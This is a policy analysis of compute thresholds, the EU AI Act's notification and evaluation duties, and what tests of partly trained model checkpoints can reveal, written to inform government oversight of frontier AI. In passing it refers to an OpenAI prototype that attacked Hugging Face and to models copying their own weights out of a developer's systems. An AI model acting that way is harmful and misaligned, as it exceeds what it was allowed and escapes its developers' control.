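California nearly enacted a law that combined a test with a gate. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training and assess the model themselves before using or releasing it. They could not have used or released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model.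 The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill, the Energy Department would run a classified testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, and nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties.

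The U.S. Senate bill, still a proposal in February 2026, would require developers to take part whether or not they deploy a system. Its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered system, and the daily fine applies even if the system never leaves the lab. Of the American measures described here, this one would do most to bring officials into a lab that releases nothing. However, the bill covers developers who build a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a lab might argue that a pure research model falls outside that phrase. The bill also sets no date for the tests, so the Energy Department would have to decide whether to start before, during or after the training run.

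Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on published safety rules and private assessors. It also sets its compute threshold at 10^26, and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. But most of its duties also depend on a company's size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also face assessments by private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

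The framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, which is an advantage over rules that cover only release. The revenue test leaves a serious gap, though. A lab that sells nothing might have so little revenue that it could fall outside both categories, however much compute it used. A lab that belongs to a large company would still be covered, because the bill adds the revenue of affiliates.

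Recent federal measures have relied less on compute. Trump's June 2026 order uses a secret hacking benchmark to decide which models qualify, so it depends less on whether compute is still a good guide to capability.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

Compute thresholds become less reliable as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for such gains. If that pace held for three years, a developer could use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that had needed 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted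 and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The growth of reinforcement learning is a more recent problem. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this technique let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would match an older one with $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data.

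Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. OpenAI had not published the figures, but Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding. Across developers, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out used less than three times its compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

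Epoch AI thought the dip in training compute would be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further gains would then require more total compute again. It expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, counting post-training compute, as the FRONTIER Act does, would make a compute threshold more reliable, but a ranking by compute can still put a weaker model above a stronger one.

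Users can also improve a model after training by using more compute at run time, letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold rule attaches duties to this run-time compute. It suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. This hundredfold gap is best read as an illustration, since the real gap will vary by task. Testers can partly compensate by giving a model plenty of run-time compute, but only if the model has come to their attention.

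A developer can also distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which gives the smaller model much of the ability for far less compute. Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the best models by about a year or less. For a government interested in unreleased models, distillation matters less than it seems, because a lab that distils its own large model has already crossed the threshold with that model. The threshold is more likely to miss a lab that distils a competitor's public model, because the lab may reach a high level of capability without starting a very large training run.

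### A threshold as a coarse filter

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but argue that a threshold only has to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. An official who uses compute this way can tolerate a few weak models crossing the threshold, because they will do poorly in the test and need no further attention. The more serious mistake is missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

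A practical reason to prefer a threshold relative to the largest training run is that it would cover fewer models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be between 103 and 306 above 10^25, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run to date would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That looks feasible given how many assessments CAISI has already completed, but there would soon be too many models above 10^25 to test.

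The forecast assumes that compute for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year and that developers would divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The shift to reinforcement learning may already have made the second assumption wrong. The forecast also covers only released models, so a government that wanted to cover unreleased ones would have more work than these figures suggest, and nobody outside the labs knows how much more.

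Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, mainly because 10^25 now covers older models that probably pose little systemic risk. But a 10^26 threshold might have missed GPT-5. In Epoch AI's cost example, the cheaper model uses about one-ninth of the compute of the expensive one. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 differed by that much, a 10^26 threshold would have covered GPT-5 only if GPT-4.5 had used more than 9 × 10^26. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would have just covered GPT-5, provided that no other lab had made a bigger run than GPT-4.5's. Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers stopped building larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this. The expert project that produced their study ended in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came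 out.

Whether the filter works therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A low threshold covers more models than officials can test, and a high one may miss a model that relies on clever training. For unreleased models, there are good reasons to set it low and require only a short report at first. A threshold low enough to cover GPT-5.6 Sol would probably also have covered the similarly sized prototype in the Hugging Face incident, and officials could have asked about it before the breach. They would still have needed some other reason to choose it for a full test.

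### How to update a threshold

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Limited testing capacity is a reason to raise it, as is the possibility that society will learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous, for example by using AI to find and fix security flaws. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because that would bring in many old models.

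The study describes three ways to update the threshold. A government could tie it to the largest known run, for instance at one-tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then keep pace automatically, but developers would find it harder to plan, and a lab might announce a huge run to raise the threshold above some of its other models. Regular reviews would give developers more notice and allow consultation, though developers could time their training around them. Alternatively, an expert body could assess the threshold continuously and react to a sudden breakthrough, but this would need permanent technical staff. The study's summary proposes reviews twice a year, while its body leans towards continuous assessment, and the two could be combined.

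Frequent review matters because training compute for leading models has risen four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that is right today would be too low by a factor of about two after six months and by a factor of 16 to 25 after two years.

The bills in Congress would make changes much slower. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years and would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. Officials therefore couldn't extend the rules to smaller companies without a vote in Congress, a limit many developers would welcome. But officials also couldn't respond if reinforcement learning or a new algorithm let developers build the most capable models below 10^26.

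A threshold tied to the largest training run can help officials find secretive labs. Officials can only use the runs they know about, and a lab that releases nothing may not disclose its own. If that lab had made the largest run, officials would underestimate the frontier and set the threshold too low. The threshold would then cover more models than they intended, but it would still cover the secretive lab's model, and the lab would have to report that model.

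## What does the EU's notification duty require, and when?

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when its model has passed 10^25 FLOP or is going to, often before the model is finished. Article 51 defines the class of models with systemic risk, to which this duty applies. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Notification does not automatically trigger a government test, so its usefulness for testing depends on how early the notice arrives, what it contains and what the Commission can do with it.

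### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the total compute used to train it, across all stages, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can adjust this threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation.

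The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these articles. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a company must also notify the Commission if it modifies someone else's model with systemic risk and uses more than a third of the original's training compute to do so, because the modified model then falls under the presumption too. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission thinks few modifications pass the one-third threshold today.

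The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had first met by the start of August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission said a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation, but called this thinking preliminary. Designation could cover a model that is unusually capable for its training compute, which a threshold would miss. But under the guidelines nobody has to report such a model, so officials would have to learn about it some other way.

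### When the two weeks begin

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers plan the compute for a large run in advance, so the duty can apply before training starts.

In its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week limit applies. If it falls short, the developer should keep tracking actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold. Suppose a lab plans a pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and starts it without notifying the Commission. Three months later it decides to use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement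 learning, which brings the expected total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks start with that decision, even though the model will not cross the threshold until partway through the extra training.

The notice can be short. The developer reports the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it reached the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so either of the two main estimates for Llama 3.1 405B would probably have been acceptable. The guidelines do not require a training schedule, a forecast of dangerous capabilities or the date when a checkpoint will be worth testing, so an official would have to ask for these.

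Two weeks is a long time on a modern cluster. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier does about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so in two weeks it adds:

14 × 2.9 × 10^24 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run that uses about 2.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations a day would reach about four times the EU's 10^25 threshold in two weeks, slightly more than all of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. If a lab settled its plans on the day such a run began and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the Commission would hear about the model only after all that training. If the lab settled its plans on 1 March and began training on 10 March, the notice would be due by 15 March. After those five days of training, the model would have reached about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

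The words "without delay" make two weeks an outer limit, so a lab that waited for no reason could be in breach. Because large training runs last for months, a two-week wait should still leave a government time to test a nearly finished model. But Article 52 does not guarantee it a chance to question the plan before training starts.

### Contesting the presumption

A developer that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can argue this in the notification. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers can submit benchmark results for a finished model, or forecasts for one they have not yet trained, based for example on small-scale experiments. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, and the tools they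 expect the model to use.

The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as the field advances. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing and reducing.

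Contesting the presumption does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties date from the moment the model met the condition, and a developer that did not comply while it waited would have been in breach since then. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. Under the guidelines, the Commission will send the developer a draft decision and give it a chance to respond before rejecting its arguments, but the guidelines set no deadline for the decision. A developer whose arguments are accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that it gave substantially incomplete or incorrect information.

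Officials may receive detailed forecasts and technical descriptions of a model that its developer considers unremarkable, but only a compute figure for one that its developer expects to be the best in the world. The AI Office could also have to answer more requests for exemption. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows as Kumar and Manning forecast, many will be far behind the frontier, and their developers could reasonably ask to be exempted.

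A developer that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with no revenue, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is small compared with the $200 million spent on pre-training in Epoch AI's cost example. The Commission can also designate the model without a notification, and the duties then apply from the time the model met the condition.

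### Six moments at which a developer could know

The Act does not define when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues divide model development into six "knowledge points" and consider each as a possible moment for the notice. They warn that the timings are approximate because labs publish little about how they work.

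| Moment | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of parameters, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
| Architecture design | 1 to 3 months before | Model architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of training data | Compute estimates still uncertain |
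| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | An architecture and training settings that have worked at small scale | The method may still change |
| Resource commitment | A few days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved computing resources | Little time for regulators to prepare |
| Training start | First day of training | Actual use of the chips so far | The developer has already committed major resources |
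| Training completion | 2 to 6 months after the start | Final compute total | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth moment, when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then the developer has fixed the configuration and can estimate compute with high confidence. An earlier notice would give officials more time but might concern a run that later shrinks or never happens, while a later one would be more accurate but would arrive after the developer had used most of the compute.

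The study is inconsistent about when this moment comes. Its table puts resource commitment between a few days and two weeks before training, while its summary recommends a notice when the developer has finalised its allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". A developer that used the full two weeks allowed for notification would still notify the Commission before training if that period began three or four weeks ahead, but could do so well into the run if it began only a few days ahead.

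The case for letting labs wait to notify until they commit resources also looks weaker for the largest models. Uncertainty about compute is a good reason to wait if a lab expects to end up near 10^25 FLOP. But a lab that plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could overestimate its compute by a factor of ten and still be well above the threshold. If it is confident the run will take place, it arguably knows months in advance that the model will qualify. Under the Commission's test, a developer may have to notify as soon as it can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. On that reading, the biggest labs could owe a notice during infrastructure planning, although the guidelines only say that they should make their estimate before the large run. An early notice for a run that the lab later cancels would take officials little effort to handle.

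Erben and colleagues argue that one early notice would not be enough, because it would reveal little about the risks of a model that nobody has trained yet. They propose a second, more detailed submission after training and a third when the model is final. They also want the first notice to cover the expected length of the run, the type and number of chips, how much of the chips' capacity will be used and the basic design of the model. These details would help officials check the compute figure and estimate roughly when the run will end, so they could schedule an evaluation that takes, in one of the paper's examples, four weeks to prepare. The Commission's guidelines call for the compute figure and the method, but do not require this series of reports.

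The scheme assumes that training has a plan, a start and an end. Erben and colleagues see a possible shift towards continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating an existing model and its compute builds up gradually. Such a developer never commits resources to one large run, so it never reaches the preferred moment for giving notice. Large-scale post-training causes a related problem, because a developer that adds a lot of reinforcement learning to an existing model can skip the architecture design and many of the scaling experiments. It may then get from the decision to a finished model much faster than the table suggests.

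The study suggests that developers should give notice when they commit to a pattern of training that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period. If one company continues training another's model, the notice should come when it is reasonably certain that the combined compute will exceed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines address part of the problem, since developers must keep tracking compute and will eventually have to report a continuously trained model.

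But the guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. A developer that notified the Commission at 10^25 and kept training to 10^26 would apparently not have to notify it again, even though the model might have become far more capable. This is a serious weakness for a government that wants to use notices to time its tests. The study's later submissions would only partly fix it, because they also depend on training coming to an end. A rule that required a new notice each time a model's compute tripled, for example, would work better for continuous training.

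### What a notice leads to

Article 55 sets out the developer's main duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave or help with something harmful), and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. According to the European Commission, serious incidents include cyberattacks related to the model and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

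These duties apply once the model meets the condition for the class. On the 100,000-chip cluster, it would do so on the fourth day of pre-training. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run and expects the developer to assess risk throughout that life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. The Act therefore requires the developer to test during training but does not put a government tester in the lab.

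Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) asks developers to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a scaling policy, and to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These points can be defined by, for example, "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Inference compute is the compute a model uses while running, and affordances are the tools and access it has. A developer could test every month, at each tenfold increase in compute, at the end of pre-training, before giving more employees access, or before connecting the model to the internet.

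This list covers most triggers other than release, and the Code applies them before and after a model goes on the market. But each developer chooses its own trigger points and only has to describe and justify them in its framework. The lighter evaluations can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full ones. If the results are worrying, the developer should test more widely or carry out a full risk assessment. Otherwise, the Code requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market and again when certain conditions for updating the developer's model report are met, so the EU's most demanding test still depends largely on release.

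Officials may learn more from the framework than from the notice, because the framework has to include the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. A developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. With the two weeks allowed for the notice, a new lab without a framework has about seven weeks in total, in which the example cluster could do 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Established developers should already have a framework, so officials would not have to wait for it.

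Signing the chapter is voluntary. In a copy from September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta and Safe Superintelligence were not on the list. The Act still binds developers who have not signed if they meet its definition of a provider. They have to show in some other way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

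### The Commission's power to evaluate

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, demand that a developer reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. Evaluation will often follow a request for information, because Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can ask for access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code.

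A notice does not oblige the Commission to use this power, and the Act sets no date for a test. But officials learn from the notice which company to ask and about which model. The guidelines mention requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission interprets as including pre-training. So the EU seems able to test a model during training if it is on its way to market, a power that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. It would have to decide to do so and have people who could do the testing.

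At first, the power is probably most useful as a threat, because a developer that expects the Commission to check its results has a reason to run better tests. That effect will fade if the Commission never evaluates a model, and it is even weaker for a company that has nothing on the EU market to recall.

### Developers that market nothing

The duty may not bind a lab that markets nothing. The Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops one, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A lab with no plans to sell could argue that it is not a provider and its model is not a general-purpose model, so neither Article 52 nor Article 55 applies. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*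 (2026), Zhang Ying describes this as a loophole built into the Act, and the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face is a good example because OpenAI never intended to release it. The Commission's guidelines narrow the loophole. They count a model as on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service the developer supplies to outsiders, or affects people's rights in the EU. They also treat all versions that a developer builds from one pre-training run as one model, so a prototype that shares its pre-training with a product is arguably covered. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has defended the rules as covering a model's whole lifecycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her defence works for a model on its way to market, but not for a company like Safe Superintelligence,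 which has no product. Only the Court of Justice could settle whether the duty binds such a company.

### Notifications and enforcement so far

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission expected any developer that was training or planning a model with systemic risk for the EU market to notify it within two weeks. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs developers to send notices through EU SEND, a confidential online platform.

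Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have made any list or designation public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many notices it has received, whether they came before or after training, or whether any developer has contested the presumption. A complete list could reveal models that a lab has not announced, so the Commission might omit those under the trade secrets exception. Even a list of released models, with the date of each notice, would show whether developers are meeting the two-week limit.

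The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, but the reported changes do not affect the duty to notify. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists new bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers particular uses of AI. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without another amendment, but it does not appear to have done so.

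Before August 2026, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to use its formal powers where these fell short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he knows the process directly but has clients with an interest in it. Other accounts give 29 August, which seems to be the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests publicly. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

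Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in earlier discussions. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear how many leading labs had to answer the safety questions. A request does not mean a company has broken the rules, and the Commission has not announced any evaluation of a model under its new power.

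The AI Office is considering closer access for outside evaluators. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access much like an employee's. Topics include whether evaluators should see models that the developer uses only internally and get advance notice of new training methods. Evaluators with that access could follow a model through training instead of waiting for a single notice at the beginning. So far the Commission has only asked for proposals, and it has not said whether it would require developers to admit these evaluators.

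## What can a test of a half-trained model show?

Officials learn from a notice under the EU AI Act that a large training run is planned or under way. To test the model at that point, they would have to ask for a checkpoint saved partway through the run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that governments might require such tests, to reduce the risk of dangerous abilities spreading or growing stronger after they appear during training. Testing a checkpoint can show what the model can already do. If the checkpoint does badly, that is only weak evidence about the finished model, because later training can make it much more capable.

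### What the tester receives

A checkpoint is a file of numbers, the model's weights, and for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B it takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To run it, testers also need the developer's code for the model's design, the program that splits text into tokens, and enough chips to hold the weights in memory. Instead, the developer can run the checkpoint on its own machines and let testers send prompts. This is simpler and keeps the weights in one place, but testers who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model or examine its internal workings, which some of the methods described below require.

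A raw pre-trained model asked how a piece of malware works might respond with a list of similar questions, as if it were completing a web page. Testers can put a few solved examples in the prompt so that the natural continuation is an answer, or briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on instructions and good responses. Without this elicitation, the test would mostly measure how badly the model follows instructions.

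### Why checkpoints look weak

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) warned that a half-trained model may not yet have gone through slow or expensive fine-tuning stages, and that its performance may not rise in proportion to compute. Anthropic committed to fine-tune such models before testing them, and said it might later run the full fine-tuning process for models at higher risk levels.

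Another reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which lets the model settle. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has not had this final phase.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *EvoLM*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after 40 billion. They also trained a separate model on only 40 billion tokens, but took it through the complete training schedule. The two scored almost the same on tests of common sense and elementary science, 49.1% for the checkpoint and 49.4% for the model that completed its schedule. They then gave both models the same brief fine-tuning and up to sixteen attempts at each problem in a set of easy competition mathematics. The checkpoint solved 9.4% of the easiest problems, and the other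 model solved 18.0%.

A tester who relied on the general tests would have missed that difference. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a frontier model. A developer could probably reduce the difference by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with a falling learning rate while the main run continues, though the study did not test this.

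### How much later training can add

Elicitation can only draw out abilities that a model already has. Later training can create new ones, which prompting cannot reveal in advance.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) tracked this in an open model for mathematics and web search during mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and post-training. It gave successive checkpoints a short fine-tuning on the same examples and then ran the same tests. Between the end of general pre-training and the end of mid-training, scores rose from 35.8% to 74.1% on a mathematics benchmark, from 43.3% to 73.8% on a coding benchmark, and from 29.6% to 72.6% on a test of following instructions. The comparison is not exact, because the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning examples three times and the others only twice. Some scores also dipped between checkpoints. Still, a tester who examined the model at the end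 of general pre-training, with reasonable elicitation, would have recorded about half of its later mathematics score.

Reinforcement learning improves a model further. Qi and colleagues found that it raised the share of mathematics problems a 4-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 22.0% to 27.8%, and the share it solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 47.6% to 58.4%. When they continued training a smaller model, its proportion of correct answers kept rising, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell. They concluded that, past a certain point, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce occasionally.

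If that is right, testers should give a checkpoint many attempts at each dangerous task and count a single success as a warning. Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 47.6% of problems when given sixteen attempts at each, far more than it solved on the first attempt afterwards. But these experiments used small models, one reinforcement learning method and mainly mathematics problems. Frontier labs use far more reinforcement learning, which may well teach skills that the base model lacked.

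If, as in Epoch AI's rough estimate described earlier, training a model to reason improves its performance as much as using ten times the pre-training compute, a checkpoint at 10^25 FLOP could end up performing like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP but no reasoning training. Testing the checkpoint without that training would then underestimate the final model's performance by the equivalent of a tenfold difference in compute.

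How much extra training a tester should try depends on what the test is for. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain one through post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost, or up to $2 million for a $200 million run. This limit is sensible if the concern is theft, since a thief could afford that much post-training and could also use it to remove the model's safety training. It is less useful for predicting what the lab will build, because labs now often spend much more than 1% on post-training.

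### Can early results predict later ones?

Much of the debate goes back to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so the rise could not be predicted from smaller models' results. If dangerous skills behaved this way, finding none at one checkpoint would be little evidence that the next checkpoint lacked them.

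In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right with probability p. It completes the task with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

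The skill improves steadily, but a test that only records completed tasks shows almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Testers can get earlier warning by also scoring each step.

Better scoring does not make every test result predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined multiple-choice tests and traced the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. A model can become steadily more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong if it gives one of the wrong options a higher probability. Its score therefore also depends on how it spreads the remaining probability across the wrong options, which is harder to forecast than its confidence in the right one.

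Scaling laws forecast a model's average error in predicting text well. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well forecasters could predict individual training runs from their early stages. They collected 682 public runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings, a description and some of the code. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than assuming the curve would stay at its last value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On the error curves of pre-training and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66, so its errors were about a third as large as those of the simple assumption. The best method that only extended the curve scored 0.62.

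Forecasts were much worse for reinforcement learning, a training stage that has become more important for frontier models. The best language model scored 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. None of the methods reliably identified runs that would fail. All of them lost most of their forecasting skill on runs with sparse records, so a government that wanted forecasts would need developers to log training in detail.

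Two other results from the study suggest that officials should also ask for records of a lab's related runs and its plan for the rest of the training. Showing the forecaster related runs cut its errors in predicting error curves by 39%. A lab has years of such runs to compare with, but an official looking at a secretive lab for the first time has none. A separate experiment compared pairs of runs that differed only in a code change that took effect after the first 20% of training. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point gave the right answer 46% of the time, but two leading language models, given a description of the change, ranked all 36 pairs correctly. A checkpoint and its record don't show such planned changes.

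All these forecasts were of training curves. A government cares more about whether a model will be able to, say, hack into a power company, and that is still hard to predict from a training curve.

#### Signs that come before an ability

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) instead looks inside the model for a mechanism that forms before the ability does. The ability was copying, meaning that a model that has seen a sequence once can continue it when it starts again. The components responsible depend on a simpler one, which attends to the previous token. In seven public series of checkpoints from three model families, the simpler component appeared first. In one model, it had formed by 1 billion tokens of training, and the copying ability first appeared at the checkpoint for 21 billion.

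That is a real advance warning, but researchers already understood how copying works. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor of the ability to help make a weapon. The researchers also had to replace their definition of when an ability appears, because an outlier late in one training run distorted it. One small model lost much of its copying mechanism late in training, so an ability found at one checkpoint may be weaker at a later one.

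*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general objection that testers cannot be sure warning signs will appear before dangerous abilities, or far enough ahead of them. If a warning sign precedes a dangerous ability by less than the interval between tests, the ability may appear before testers see the sign.

#### Testing how a model responds to training

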